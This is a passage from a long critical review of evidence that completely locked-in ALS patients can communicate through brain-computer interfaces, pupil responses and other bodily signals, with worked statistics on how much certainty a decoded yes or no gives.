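Spüler also doubted a second report of success from the same year. Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017), in *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, put a vibrating pad on each of the patient's wrists and a third on the shoulder or back as a distraction. To answer yes or no, the patient silently counted the pulses on one wrist or the other, and the system checked the EEG for the P300 that the counted pulses should produce. One completely locked-in woman got nine of ten known-answer questions right and another got seven. A third did so badly in practice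 runs that the doctors never asked her any questions. Guger runs the company that developed the device, and four of his co-authors work for it.

Spüler argued that ten questions are too few and that the scores are not significantly better than chance. A guesser would get nine or more out of ten right only about once in 93 attempts, but nine patients took the question test. If all nine were guessing, there would be a 9% chance that at least one of them would score that high. Looking at each patient separately may be too harsh, however. The two women together answered 16 of 20 questions correctly, and a guesser would get at least 16 right only about once in 170 attempts. This would have justified testing both women again on other days with many more questions. The published evidence comes from a single short session with each of them.

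*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* (Okahara, Takano and colleagues, 2018) reports far more data on one patient, a 37-year-old woman who lost her last eye movements six weeks after the study began. The researchers taped her eyes open and placed a flickering light to one side. Activity in the visual cortex follows the rhythm of such a light, and does so more strongly when the person pays attention to it, even without looking straight at it. On each trial, the researchers told her to attend to the light or ignore it.

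Over 27 months and 240 trials, her brain activity matched the instruction 78.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Luck cannot explain that result over so many trials, though the system did not beat chance in every session. Her family also used the system to ask her questions. The researchers worried that single answers might be unreliable, so they asked nine times whether she wanted to give her father a box of beer for Father's Day, and her answers were consistent. She answered no by ignoring the light, so here too a no could have meant that she was asleep.

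### A man who spelled "goulash soup"

The strongest evidence comes from Birbaumer and Chaudhary themselves. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a German man born in 1985 who developed ALS at about 30. When he could no longer use an eye tracker, his family read his eye movements, and later a computer did so using electrodes around his eyes. He last communicated this way in February 2019. The next month, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes each in the areas of his brain that plan and control movement.

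He had agreed to the operation while he could still answer with his eyes. Two doctors from the research team visited him at home and talked at length with his wife and sister, his legal representatives, to make sure he firmly wanted it. The two women then gave written permission. A family judge reviewed the documents, visited him and approved the operation. This avoided the problem Glannon raised, that a patient may need the implant before they can consent to it, but only because the man had foreseen losing the ability to answer with his eyes and asked for an alternative in advance.

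For almost three months, the researchers could not get a consistent signal from the implant, whether they asked him to imagine moving his hands, tongue or feet or to try the eye movements he had once used. On day 86 they began playing him a tone that reflected his own brain activity. The computer measured how often cells near one or a few electrodes fired and converted the rate into a pitch between 120 and 480 hertz, which it updated four times a second. He practised matching the tone to a high or low target, and then answered questions by holding it high for yes or low for no. Both answers therefore required him to control the tone. If he did neither, the system recorded a time-out.

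It is unclear what he did mentally to change the pitch. The Wyss Center's *Completely locked-in man uses brain-computer interface to communicate* attributes the change to attempted movements, but a later analysis that Birbaumer co-wrote, *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024), describes the strategy as unknown.

From day 106 he used the tone to spell. A synthesised voice read out groups of letters, and once he accepted a group, it read out that group's letters one at a time. He began by copying his own name and those of his wife and son. The next day he spelled a message thanking Birbaumer and the team.

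In the practice runs just before spelling, the patient hit the right target in 86.6% of 5,700 trials. The researchers worked with him on 135 days. On 28 of those days, they did not try the speller because his control of the tone was too poor. They tried it on the other 107, and he produced intelligible text on 44 of them. He averaged about one character a minute.

The patient could control the tone well but failed to produce readable text on most days. Choosing a letter takes several yes-or-no decisions, so errors add up. If a letter takes six decisions and each is right 86.6% of the time, the letter will be right only about 42% of the time. The *Peer Review File*, the team's published correspondence with its referees, records that good control in practice was a poor predictor of intelligible spelling.

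A referee also asked for an objective measure, such as the share of wrong letters. The researchers replied that they had too few copying tests to calculate one, and that in free spelling someone has to guess what the patient meant. Instead, three members of the team had rated the text for intelligibility. They had an interest in the result, and some messages needed generous interpretation, such as "Kop?f immerlqz gerad", which counted as a request to keep the patient's head always straight.

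His longer messages are much harder to dismiss as meaning that hopeful people found in noise than a few short ones like this. He asked for goulash soup and then pea soup, both given through his feeding tube, and for an album by the band Tool, played loud. He wanted his head raised high when visitors came, and more gel on his eyes. He asked his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. On the last day of the published record, he wrote that his biggest wish was a new bed and to come along to a barbecue the next day. Random letter choices would essentially never produce such sentences, and Chaudhary and colleagues have published the data and code.

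These messages are also better evidence of his wants than any yes in the 2017 study could have been, because nobody had to think of the question first and because the content of the messages provides a check on the decoder. A wrong yes-or-no answer looks the same as a right one, but a decoder that fails during spelling usually produces gibberish. The 63 days of unintelligible output were bad for the patient, but they let his carers see that the system was not working.

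### Four answers and a confident caretaker

Most patients will not want electrodes in their brain. In *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient*, Liu, Racz and colleagues (2025) tried to get similar control with electrodes on the scalp. They worked with a 58-year-old man with ALS in 2024, a few months before he died. He had no reliable way of communicating, though no clinician had formally diagnosed him as completely locked-in.

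The man took part in seven sessions of about 45 minutes each. The researchers used the first three to train a decoder. When told "Make it noisy", he was to find a mental state that strengthened two of his EEG rhythms, and when told "Make it clean", he was to let them weaken again. In the last four sessions, noisy meant yes and clean meant no, and a tone indicated which answer the system was currently detecting. As in the Japanese study, the system would tend to record a no if he did nothing.

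Some of the questions were about general knowledge, such as "Do human hearts beat?" and "Does a year have 1000 days?" His answers to these were better than chance in the second and third question sessions, and at chance in the first and last. The other questions, in the last three sessions, were about his needs. Each follow-up depended on his previous answer, so a no to "Are you comfortable?" might lead to a question about back pain. The system did better on these questions, and in the final session it was 100% accurate. Liu and colleagues expressed the resulting message as a statement that he was uncomfortable, his back hurt and he wanted a massage on his lower back.

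The decoder did no better than chance on answers the researchers could check, even though its score was perfect that same day on answers they had no way to check.

The perfect score covers just four questions. A guesser would match the true answers to all four once in 16 attempts, and nobody knew the true answers. After each question, the man's caretaker rated their confidence in his answer from 1 to 5, based on how well they knew him, the time of day and any cues in his behaviour. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct.

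If the decoder had produced yes and no at random, many of its answers would still have seemed right to the caretaker. A man who has been paralysed for years may well have a sore back and like a massage. If the caretaker found 80% of random answers believable, there would have been a 41% chance of the caretaker believing all four. Judging by the message, the answers were one no and three yeses, so a decoder that always produced yes could have matched three of them.

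The scoring also fails if the decoder works. If the man's back felt fine that day and he truthfully answered no to the question about pain, a caretaker who was sure that his back hurt would have rated the answer low, and the researchers would have counted a correct answer as an error. The score measures agreement with the caretaker, who could have guessed without a machine. It therefore penalizes answers that surprise the people around the patient, which are the most valuable ones.

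Liu and colleagues suggest that he did better on questions about his needs because they mattered to him. This is plausible, since someone in pain has little reason to care how many days there are in a year, but the only evidence for it is the score it is meant to explain. Personal questions with checkable answers could have tested the idea. For example, if he still had feeling in his hand, the researchers could have laid a warm or cold cloth on it and asked whether it felt cold. The caretaker could also have written down the answer they expected before hearing the decoder's, which would at least have kept the decoder's answer from influencing their judgement.

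The EEG recordings offer some separate evidence that he could control his brain activity. Over several areas of his scalp, one rhythm was stronger when the task called for "noisy" than when it called for "clean". But the researchers tested this difference on overlapping two-second stretches of recording and shuffled them as if they were independent, the same kind of error that Goldfine and colleagues found in the beep experiment. The most persuasive part of the study is the two sessions in which he answered general-knowledge questions better than chance, though each included only a handful of questions.

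Liu and colleagues counted the 2022 implant recipient as the only earlier published case of a completely locked-in patient communicating through a brain-computer interface. They left out the Japanese woman, whose 240 trials provide much better evidence than their own study.

### Is the mind still intact?

All of these studies depend on the patient still being able to think clearly. Some patients with ALS also develop frontotemporal dementia, which damages the parts of the brain involved in planning and language. Popular accounts often overlook this and treat a clear mind as part of the definition of being locked in, on the grounds that ALS spares the mind. One of Guger's patients, who had been diagnosed with frontotemporal dementia and still had some eye movement, managed the simplest counting task but failed the harder version needed for answering questions.

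Another reason for doubt is that, as Spüler pointed out, the brain rhythms of the patients in the 2017 study had slowed. The strongest rhythm in three of the four was between 6 and 7 cycles per second, and in the fourth it was 8, the bottom of the range that researchers use as a marker of alertness and mental ability. This slowing could mean impaired thinking or an altered state of consciousness, and it might explain why attempts to communicate kept failing. These measurements come from the retracted study, but Spüler notes that another group found similar slowing in late-stage ALS. The two men whom Gobert and colleagues examined are more worrying, because their brains had shrunk and their responses to tones were fading.

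Implants work far better in people who can still move part of their body. One person with late-stage ALS used an implant independently at home for about seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, and another held conversations by attempting to speak. Silvoni and colleagues point out that the second person could still move his eyes and neck. The German patient never controlled his implant that well, although its electrodes were recording from plenty of cells. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including disease in the cells, years without any sensation from moving muscles, and a shortened attention span. Only some of these would mean his thinking had changed.

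The patient's sentences suggest that his mind had not changed much. Silvoni and colleagues note that he remembered which letters belonged to which group, suggested improvements to the software, and switched to English for the researchers who were not native German speakers. No one has reported giving him a standard cognitive test, so the case for an intact mind rests entirely on what he wrote. He wrote intelligibly on fewer than half of the days when he tried. On the other days he may have been drowsy or confused, or he may have been lucid while the decoder wasn't working, and the recordings can't be used to distinguish these possibilities.

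His case is also evidence against the idea that goal-directed thinking dies out. Birbaumer's team conceded in 2017 that a single patient who learned to control such a system after becoming completely locked-in would disprove it. This man did, and Silvoni and colleagues, Birbaumer among them, now want to reformulate the hypothesis. But he gained control of the tone about four months after his last successful communication, while one of the women in the 2017 study had been completely locked-in for more than four years. His case is little evidence of what happens to a mind after that long.

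It is also not quite certain that he was completely locked-in. After he could no longer communicate with his eyes, the researchers still found tiny differences in his eye signals between yes and no, but only by combining dozens of trials. They admit that more sensitive equipment might have detected some remaining voluntary movement. The diagnosis depends partly on how thoroughly clinicians look for movement, so one clinic might call a patient completely locked-in when another would find a twitch the patient could use to communicate.

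It would be a mistake to treat either the German patient or Gobert's two men as typical. The German patient's brain scan before surgery showed no shrinkage, while theirs showed a great deal. A family whose relative has stopped responding could ask for a similar scan, and for a listening test repeated over several weeks. Neither would be conclusive, but they might help the family judge whether an operation is worth the risk.

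## How much certainty a decoded answer gives

Suppose Ruth, a locked-in woman in a nursing home, answers questions through a brain-computer interface. Its decoder is right 70% of the time, both when she means yes and when she means no. A nurse asks, "Do you want to move to a single room?" and the decoder outputs yes.

The 70% is the chance of a decoded yes if Ruth wants to move. The nurse needs to know the chance that Ruth wants to move if the decoded answer is yes, which can be much lower.

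### What a single yes is worth

Doctors face the same problem with medical tests. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among 100,000 people, the test will be positive for 99 of the 100 who are ill and 999 of the 99,900 who are not, so only 9% of the people who test positive have the disease.

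For Ruth, the prior corresponds to the disease's rarity. It is the probability, before anyone asks her, that she wants to move. Her family put it at 10%, because she has always liked company. In 1,000 such situations, she would want to move in 100, and the decoder would produce a yes in 70 of those. She would want to stay in the other 900, and the decoder would produce a mistaken yes in 270 of those. So 70 of the 340 yeses would be right, and a yes raises the probability that she wants to move from 10% to about 21%.

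Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a decoded yes if she wants to move, divided by the chance of one if she doesn't. Here it is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying 1/9 by 2.33 gives odds of about 0.26, which is again a probability of about 21%.

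A friend of Ruth's who had thought it 50% likely that she wanted to move would think it 70% likely after the same yes. Nobody can look up the right prior for one person's wish about one room, so the people who know her have to guess. If they guess wrong, a single answer will do little to correct them, so they have reason to ask again rather than dismiss a surprising answer.

### Asking again

If the nurse asks five times and gets five yeses, she multiplies the odds by 2.33 five times, and the probability that Ruth wants to move rises from 10% to about 88%. This assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one question doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

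With this decoder, each no cancels one yes, so three yeses and two noes count the same as a single yes and leave the probability at 21%. The majority of five answers is right 84% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time, but those figures average over all votes, from narrow to unanimous. Starting from even odds, the majority answer is 70% likely to be right after a vote of three to two and 99% likely after a vote of five to none, so the nurse should write down the count as well as the majority answer.

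She also has to decide in advance how many times to ask. If she keeps asking until she gets a yes, she will get one within five attempts 83% of the time, even if Ruth wants to stay. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran published tests on recordings made without commands and measured a similar effect with one of them. A single run of that test gave a false positive for 14% of 639 people, but 63% had at least one false positive in seven runs.

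Combining repeated attempts does make decoding more accurate in healthy volunteers. Nagels-Coune, Benitez-Andonegui and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, used near-infrared spectroscopy to tell whether each of 18 people was imagining drawing shapes or walking through their home. With a shorter training period, the decoder was right on 58% of single attempts and 62% of majority votes over five attempts. With twice as much training data, the figures were 61% and 75%. If errors were independent across attempts, the majority votes would have been right about 65% and 69% of the time. The first result was slightly lower than expected and the second slightly higher, but each comparison included only 108 votes, so both differences could be due to chance.

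In *It takes two (seconds)*, ten healthy adults answered questions about their lives by briefly imagining speech and movement. The decoder was right 68% of the time on single attempts and 86% when it combined ten attempts. Combining four gave the most information per minute, because the accuracy gained from further attempts didn't make up for the extra time.

### Errors that come together

Those volunteers were awake and cooperative throughout a short experiment. With patients, the cause of a mistake is often still present when someone repeats the question.

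Suppose the decoder's 70% accuracy for Ruth is an average. In two-thirds of her sessions she is alert and the decoder is right 80% of the time. In the rest she is drowsy and it is right half the time. After five yeses in one session, the probability that she wants to move is now 71%, not 88%, because she may have been drowsy for all five. If the five yeses came from five separate sessions, and being drowsy in one session didn't make her more or less likely to be drowsy in another, the probability would be 88% again.

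Drowsiness may be especially hard to avoid in completely locked-in patients. *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* reports that the condition can break up deep sleep and disturb the daily sleep-wake cycle. It recommends monitoring these patients' alertness whenever someone tries to communicate with them.

A decoder that gets stuck on one answer does more damage. Suppose Ruth's decoder is stuck on yes in one session out of ten and is otherwise right 70% of the time. Five yeses in a row now raise the probability that she wants to move to only about 21%, roughly the same as a single yes did before. Twenty in a row would leave it at 10%. A decoder that is right 70% of the time should hardly ever produce 20 yeses in a row, even if she wants to move, so such a run is evidence of a fault and gives the nurse almost no information about what Ruth wants.

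A milder bias is harder to notice. If the decoder recognises 90% of Ruth's yeses but only 50% of her noes, its average accuracy is still 70%. But half of her noes come out as yeses, so a decoded yes multiplies the odds that she means yes by only 1.8. Five decoded yeses raise the probability to only 68%, even if the errors are independent.

The signal can also drift during a session. Du Bois and colleagues list fatigue, arousal, medication and learning among the causes. If drift reduced accuracy to 40%, asking the question nine times and taking the majority answer would reduce it further, to 27%.

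To counter drift and bias while patients practised, du Bois and colleagues subtracted the decoder's average output over the previous 35 seconds. This suits practice sessions because the two imagined movements come up equally often in random order. In a real conversation, Ruth might answer yes to four questions in a row. The average would then shift towards yes, and subtracting it would weaken her next yes.

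### Short tests and lopsided ones

The nurse knows that the decoder is right 70% of the time only because someone tested it on questions with known answers. If the test was short, a guesser could have scored just as well. Someone guessing on four yes-or-no questions will get all four right once in 16 attempts, on average. The table shows how many correct yes-or-no answers are needed for a guesser's chance of doing as well to fall below 5%.

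| Questions | Correct answers needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no score is enough | – |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 48 | 31 | 65% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |

Researchers usually calculate such thresholds with a standard formula, but it can be misapplied to small tests. *See, Hear, or Feel* tested a code with four possible answers, so a guesser would be right 25% of the time. Its threshold was 33% for 72 attempts and 50% for six. For the longer tests, it counted a score equal to the threshold as a success. If the same rule were applied to the six-attempt test, three right answers would be enough, and a guesser would pass 17% of the time. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* uses the formula but requires a score above the threshold.

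Beating chance does not establish how accurate a decoder is. If Ruth's 70% came from 14 correct answers out of 20, her decoder's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Repeating the question compounds any error in the accuracy estimate. Five independent yeses would raise a 10% prior to 46% if the true accuracy were 60%, and to 99% if it were 80%.

A decoder's score also depends on the mix of correct answers in the test. If the answer to 18 of 20 questions is yes, a decoder that always outputs yes will score 90%. *EEG-Based BCI System Using Adaptive Features Extraction and Classification Procedures* warns that even an accuracy this high can be meaningless when the classes are unbalanced or there are too few trials.

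One common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a decoder's agreement with the true answers exceeds the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (p_a − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of answers the decoder got right. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share we would expect it to get right if its outputs were unrelated to the questions, given how often it produced each answer and how often each was true. For the decoder that always produces yes, p_a and p_e are both 90%, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance. If Ruth's test had equal numbers of yes and no questions, her decoder's kappa would be (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.4.

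*Combining detrended cross-correlation analysis with Riemannian geometry-based classification* uses a scale on which the "fair" range ends at 0.4. Liu and colleagues obtained values above 0.20 in their patient's two better sessions with general-knowledge questions. In a balanced test, 0.20 corresponds to 60% accuracy.

Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, note that kappa can behave unexpectedly when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the questions in Ruth's test had the answer yes, her decoder's kappa would fall from 0.4 to about 0.19, even though the decoder would recognise each answer just as well as before.

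A confusion matrix, which shows how often the decoder was right for yes and for no separately, is more informative than an average. Thompson and colleagues consider it impractical for a speller with 36 symbols, because it would have 1,296 entries, but for yes and no it has only four. The nurse can calculate the likelihood ratios from those four numbers alone, and can also see any bias that doesn't show up in the average.

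### When silence counts as no

Nagels-Coune and colleagues point out that in most yes-or-no systems that use near-infrared spectroscopy, the patient imagines something for yes and rests for no. So sleep, inattention and a refusal to answer all look like no, as they do with the flickering light in the Japanese study.

*Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* describes a man who imagined playing tennis to answer yes and rested to answer no. The system decoded that he had heard his own last name, was not in pain and felt safe. He could still answer with his eyes, and those answers matched all three. Without them, the evidence that he was not in pain would have been the absence of the brain activity produced by imagining tennis. That activity would also have been absent if he had ignored the question because he was in too much pain to concentrate.

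Even a perfect decoder doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ruth uses such a code and is asleep or distracted for a third of the questions. Every decoded yes is real, but if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, one in four decoded noes is for a question she would have answered yes had she been awake and attentive. Repeating the question while she is still asleep doesn't help, because it produces another no.

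Liu and colleagues' system also treated baseline activity as no. It kept a running probability for each answer, to which each new reading contributed 5%, and recorded a time-out if neither answer reached its threshold within 20 seconds. The time-out protects against signals that waver between yes and no, but not against a patient who is mentally absent, because a resting brain can reach the threshold for no.

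A safer code uses a different mental task for each answer, as Monti's team did with tennis and the house. Nagels-Coune and colleagues had volunteers imagine drawing during one ten-second period for yes, or walking through their home during another for no. When the decoder combined five attempts, it was right 67% of the time using the signal from oxygenated blood and 58% using the signal from deoxygenated blood. Earlier studies in which healthy volunteers rested for no had average accuracies between 62 and 82%. The second task therefore did not obviously improve accuracy, and a weak patient may find it tiring. But neither answer should look like rest, so a missing signal should not be mistaken for a no.

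That advantage disappears if the decoder has to choose between yes and no every time, and a sleeping patient's brain activity would then produce a series of random answers. A decoder that may also report "no answer decoded" can leave out the unclear cases. Suppose Ruth's decoder declines to classify the 40 least clear of every 100 answers and is right on 48 of the other 60. Its accuracy on the answers it gives is 80%, and a single yes now raises the probability that she wants to move from 10% to 31%, rather than 21%. However, the nurse has to ask many questions again. Anyone who reports the 80% should also report the 40 missing answers, since a decoder can achieve high accuracy by classifying only the clearest answers.

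*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* treats the absence of a response in an awareness test as a null result rather than a negative one. Staff could likewise record a missing answer from Ruth as unknown, not as a hesitant no.

### From her name to her wishes

All the calculations above assume that the decoder is as accurate when the nurse asks whether Ruth wants to move as it was on questions with known answers, such as those about her name or her brothers.

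In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, Birbaumer (2024) describes how his team moved from questions with known answers to questions about what a person wanted. They first asked 40 to 60 known-answer questions to train the decoder, then another 20 to 40 with feedback. They went on to questions such as "Do you want to be turned?" only when the decoder was consistently right on more than 65 to 70% of the known answers. Consistency matters because guessing would get at least 13 of 20 right in about one run in eight. The team also asked questions with the opposite meaning and repeated everything on different days, and the computer gave no answer if it could not classify a response. Spüler could not reproduce some of the team's near-infrared results, so the procedure did not guarantee a working decoder.

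The carry-over is more believable if the known-answer questions closely resemble the preference questions. "Is your name Ruth?" is short, emotionally neutral and easy to answer at once, whereas "Do you want to move to a single room?" is longer, and Ruth may still be making up her mind when recording starts. Nagels-Coune and colleagues began recording only after their volunteers reported having an answer and the matching task clearly in mind, but Ruth cannot report this. If the decoder classifies her first five seconds of activity, it may record indecision as an answer. Testers could use known-answer questions of the same length and grammatical form, leave the same pause after each, and include some that matter to her, such as whether her sister is coming today.

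They could also use the preference question itself as a test. The nurse would tell Ruth that this is practice and ask her to answer yes to the question about the room, and later no. If the decoder's output matched the answers she was told to give, it would be responding to Ruth's choice of answer and not to her feelings about moving. Practice would still be easier than answering for real, because she would not have to decide anything.

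Because accuracy can change from one run to the next, known-answer questions should also come before, between and after the real ones. If the decoder gets Ruth's name wrong just before and just after she answers a question about the room, the nurse has good reason to set that answer aside, even if the decoder scored well last week.

Reversing the question is a further check. If Ruth wants to move, she should answer yes to "Do you want to move to a single room?" and no to "Do you want to stay in this room?" A decoder stuck on yes would give contradictory answers. Reversal also helps with the decoder that recognises 90% of her yeses and 50% of her noes. Two yeses to the original question would raise the probability that she wants to move from 10% to 26%, but a yes to the original question and a no to the reversed one would raise it to 50%.

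The two questions have to be opposites. Birbaumer gives "you are happy" as a check on "Are you depressed?", but a person may be neither. Inserting "not" is also risky, since a no to "Do you not want to move?" could mean that the patient wants to move or that they don't. If the system reads rest as no, a sleeping patient will produce a no to both questions, which at least shows that something is wrong.

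Ruth's answers may agree for weeks and still not express her preference. The decoder may have picked up a passive reaction. If the thought of moving excites her and the thought of staying bores her, her brain may respond differently to the two questions every time, without her answering either. The practice test with instructed answers could detect this, but it would not show whether Ruth thinks the home puts people in single rooms when they are about to die, or whether she keeps saying yes because she believes her roommate wants her gone.

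Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too. Ruth may have changed her mind after a bad night, or she may have switched to no because the nurse kept asking and she assumed yes was the wrong answer.

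## Bodily signals and preferences read without an answer

Some patients who cannot speak can still answer yes without a brain recording, by tensing a muscle, changing their breathing or widening their pupils on purpose. The equipment for measuring these signals is usually much cheaper than a brain scanner. Pupils, breath and muscles also change when nobody is trying to communicate, and researchers have used these passive signals, along with passive brain activity, to work out what people like or would choose.

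### Doing sums to say yes

Few people can widen their pupils at will, but working on a hard arithmetic problem widens most people's pupils. Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *Pupil responses allow communication in locked-in syndrome patients*, used this effect to let people answer questions. An operator asks a question with a known answer, such as "Are you 20 years old?" According to Science Codex's *Questions answered with the pupils of your eyes*, the system reads out one possible answer five seconds later and the other five seconds after that. An arithmetic problem appears on a screen with each answer. The patient works on the problem shown with the answer they want to give and ignores the other, while a camera tracks their pupil and a laptop works out which problem made it widen. Popular Science's *Paralyzed Patients Communicate By Controlling Their Pupils* (2013) gives 24 × 57 as an example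 and says the patient need not solve the problem correctly or even finish it.

The system correctly decoded the answers of six healthy volunteers 84 to 99% of the time, according to Discover's *Paralyzed Patients Communicate Via Their Pupils*. For locked-in patients whose upper brain still worked, the range was about 67 to 84%. The Los Angeles Times' *Pupil response may help brain-damaged patients communicate* (2013) reports that three of seven locked-in patients did well with the standard settings, and that two more passed 70% after the researchers adjusted the system. Of four other patients with more widespread brain damage, only one finished the trial, and his answers were no better than guesses.

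A minimally conscious man could not answer questions this way. But when the researchers pointed to one of the sums, his pupils widened at the right time in more than 80% of trials, so he could at least follow a command.

The sums make the pupil's response deliberate. The researchers could instead have looked for the pupil's spontaneous reaction to making a decision. MedCity News' *Could locked-in patients soon communicate without spelling* (2013) quotes their explanation that this reaction might depend on how hard the decision was.

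Anxiety and pain also widen pupils, Mark Delargy, a rehabilitation physician, told the Los Angeles Times. Steady pain should affect the result little, because it is present during both sums. Preference questions pose a greater problem. If someone asks a patient whether she wants to go on living on a ventilator, hearing "yes" or "no" may widen her pupils before she has looked at any sum. Test questions about her age would not reveal this problem, but it might show up if she were instructed how to answer the ventilator question, as suggested for Ruth.

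It is also unclear whether the method would work for the patients who need it most. Stoll and colleagues hoped to try it with completely locked-in patients, but the people they tested could still move their eyes, as Birbaumer pointed out to the Los Angeles Times.

Later researchers used the arithmetic mainly to look for command-following. In *Automated pupillometry to detect command following in neurological patients*, 70% of healthy volunteers and 40% of conscious patients passed, so a negative result, as with EEG or fMRI, is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. For *Covert Consciousness in Acute Brain Injury Revealed by Automated Pupillometry*, researchers gave patients sets of five sums and counted how many made their pupils widen. At least three did so for 17.8% of patients who were in a coma or had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 50.0% of those who were minimally conscious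 or better, and 76.9% of healthy volunteers. When the researchers required four sums instead of three, the figure for the first group fell to about 6 or 7%, so most of the patients in that group who passed had done so with exactly three.

A drug trial, *Stimulants for disorders of consciousness in the intensive care unit*, repeated the pupil test about 12 times on each of 48 patients. Only 70 of the 590 recordings met the three-sum threshold, but 25 patients met it at least once. If those 70 recordings had been spread among the patients at random, about 37 patients would have had at least one. The lower number is some evidence that certain patients were doing the sums, although those patients may also have had more tests or pupils that dilate more readily. The 17 recordings with four or five dilations came from 12 patients, close to the 14 expected by chance.

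### Muscles, breath and saliva

Electromyography can detect muscle contractions too weak to cause movement. Bekinschtein and colleagues (2008), in *Can electromyography objectively detect voluntary movement in disorders of consciousness?*, recorded hand muscles in ten patients while giving them spoken commands. Muscle activity rose specifically after the command to move in one of eight patients diagnosed as vegetative and in both patients diagnosed as minimally conscious. A patient who responds this way could then answer questions by trying to move one hand for yes and the other for no.

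Sniffing depends partly on the soft palate, at the back of the roof of the mouth, which many paralysed people can still control. Anton Plotkin and colleagues built a controller that uses a small tube in the nose to measure changes in pressure. According to Scientific American's *The Power of Sniff*, 13 of 15 disabled patients used it to write messages or surf the web, one steered his wheelchair with it, and one made no progress. As with the goulash soup, written messages are stronger evidence than a percentage on a short yes-or-no test. But sniffing is a voluntary movement, so by definition a completely locked-in patient cannot do it.

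The lemon-and-milk code began with such a patient. According to Boing Boing's *How totally paralyzed people communicate* (2007), which relies on a New Scientist article, Birbaumer wanted to ask a 46-year-old woman whether she would like electrodes in her brain, but had no way of getting her answer. His colleague Barbara Wilhelm saw a device for measuring the acidity of saliva in an electronics shop, and the team trained the woman to answer by imagining the two tastes. Wilhelm and colleagues published the case in 2006. It involved a single patient, and a dry mouth or a recent feed could plausibly change the reading too. That is limited evidence on which to base a decision about brain surgery.

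*Estimation method of attentional object using spatial frequency selectivity in pupillary response* (2026) proposes a pupil code that doesn't require the user to do arithmetic. The user sees images that combine two pictures, and the system infers from the pupil which picture they are attending to. Someone could switch on a lamp by attending to icons for "controller", "light" and "on" in turn. This takes less effort than arithmetic, but the response is less clearly deliberate, because people also attend to things they don't want, such as a spider on the wall.

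### Predicting a choice nobody has made

Like attention, the brain's assessment of what something is worth can be involuntary. Some brain areas become more or less active according to how much a person values what they are looking at. These include the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes; the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; and the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deeper in the brain. To predict choices from this activity, researchers record it while people look at various items, then find out what those people choose. They fit a model that links the activity to the choices and test it on choices that were not used to fit it.

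People normally make their choices in the scanner, so the recording may include activity from the act of choosing. In *Neural activity reveals preferences without choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel instead scanned people who were looking at pictures of snack foods with no decision to make, and had them choose between foods afterwards. They used the scans to predict choices involving new foods and choices by new groups of people. They concluded that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach was feasible, which is a more modest claim than the title suggests.

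The predictions for new people matter most for a patient who cannot answer, because a model has no recorded choices of hers to learn from. It would have to rely on other people's choices. Although the scans contained no choices, the model could not have learned to predict preferences without them. A patient's predicted preference would therefore be a guess that she chooses as others did when their brains responded in a similar way.

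Recordings from single cells seem more direct. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025), people with electrodes in their brains made decisions that involved waiting. Decoders identified the choice with 78% accuracy from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and about 73% from cells in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion. The researchers pooled cells from all the participants, so these accuracies don't apply to any one person. They also selected cells that responded to the choice and used each cell's best half-second, which may have inflated the accuracies. Decoders could also identify whether a decision was difficult from the amygdala cells with 74% accuracy, about the same as for the choice itself.

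*Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) goes furthest towards a working device. It uses recordings of monkeys' orbitofrontal cells to predict their choices, as a step towards an interface that responds to how much the user values something. The researchers also tried to forecast the cells' activity to predict each choice sooner, but this worked only when the forecasting program's input included what the monkey was being offered. Researchers know the options in a laboratory, but what a nursing home patient most wants may be something nobody has offered.

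Perhaps the best recent evidence on what these signals measure comes from research on markets. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) analysed scans of 37 people deciding whether to fund projects and 40 choosing videos. They used the scans to forecast the choices of online groups of 2,956 and 992 people. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex accounted for 25% of the variation in the projects' popularity and 22% in the videos'. The scanned people's own choices accounted for only 10% and 0.5%.

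It may seem odd that a person's brain could forecast other people's choices better than the person's own choices do. The researchers explain it by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

value to one person = value shared with other people + value particular to that person

In this account, the nucleus accumbens mostly reflects an early emotional response that people share. The medial prefrontal cortex adds memories, circumstances and other considerations that differ between people. The scans fit this account. Accumbens responses to the same items were clearly correlated across people, whereas medial prefrontal responses were less similar. Medial prefrontal activity predicted individuals' choices trial by trial but did not forecast the crowd's choices.

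A signal that generalises from one brain to another is useful to a company, which can scan a few dozen people and learn about thousands. A patient's family already knows that most people like companionship and dislike pain. They want to know how this patient differs from most people, which the signals that generalise best are the least likely to show.

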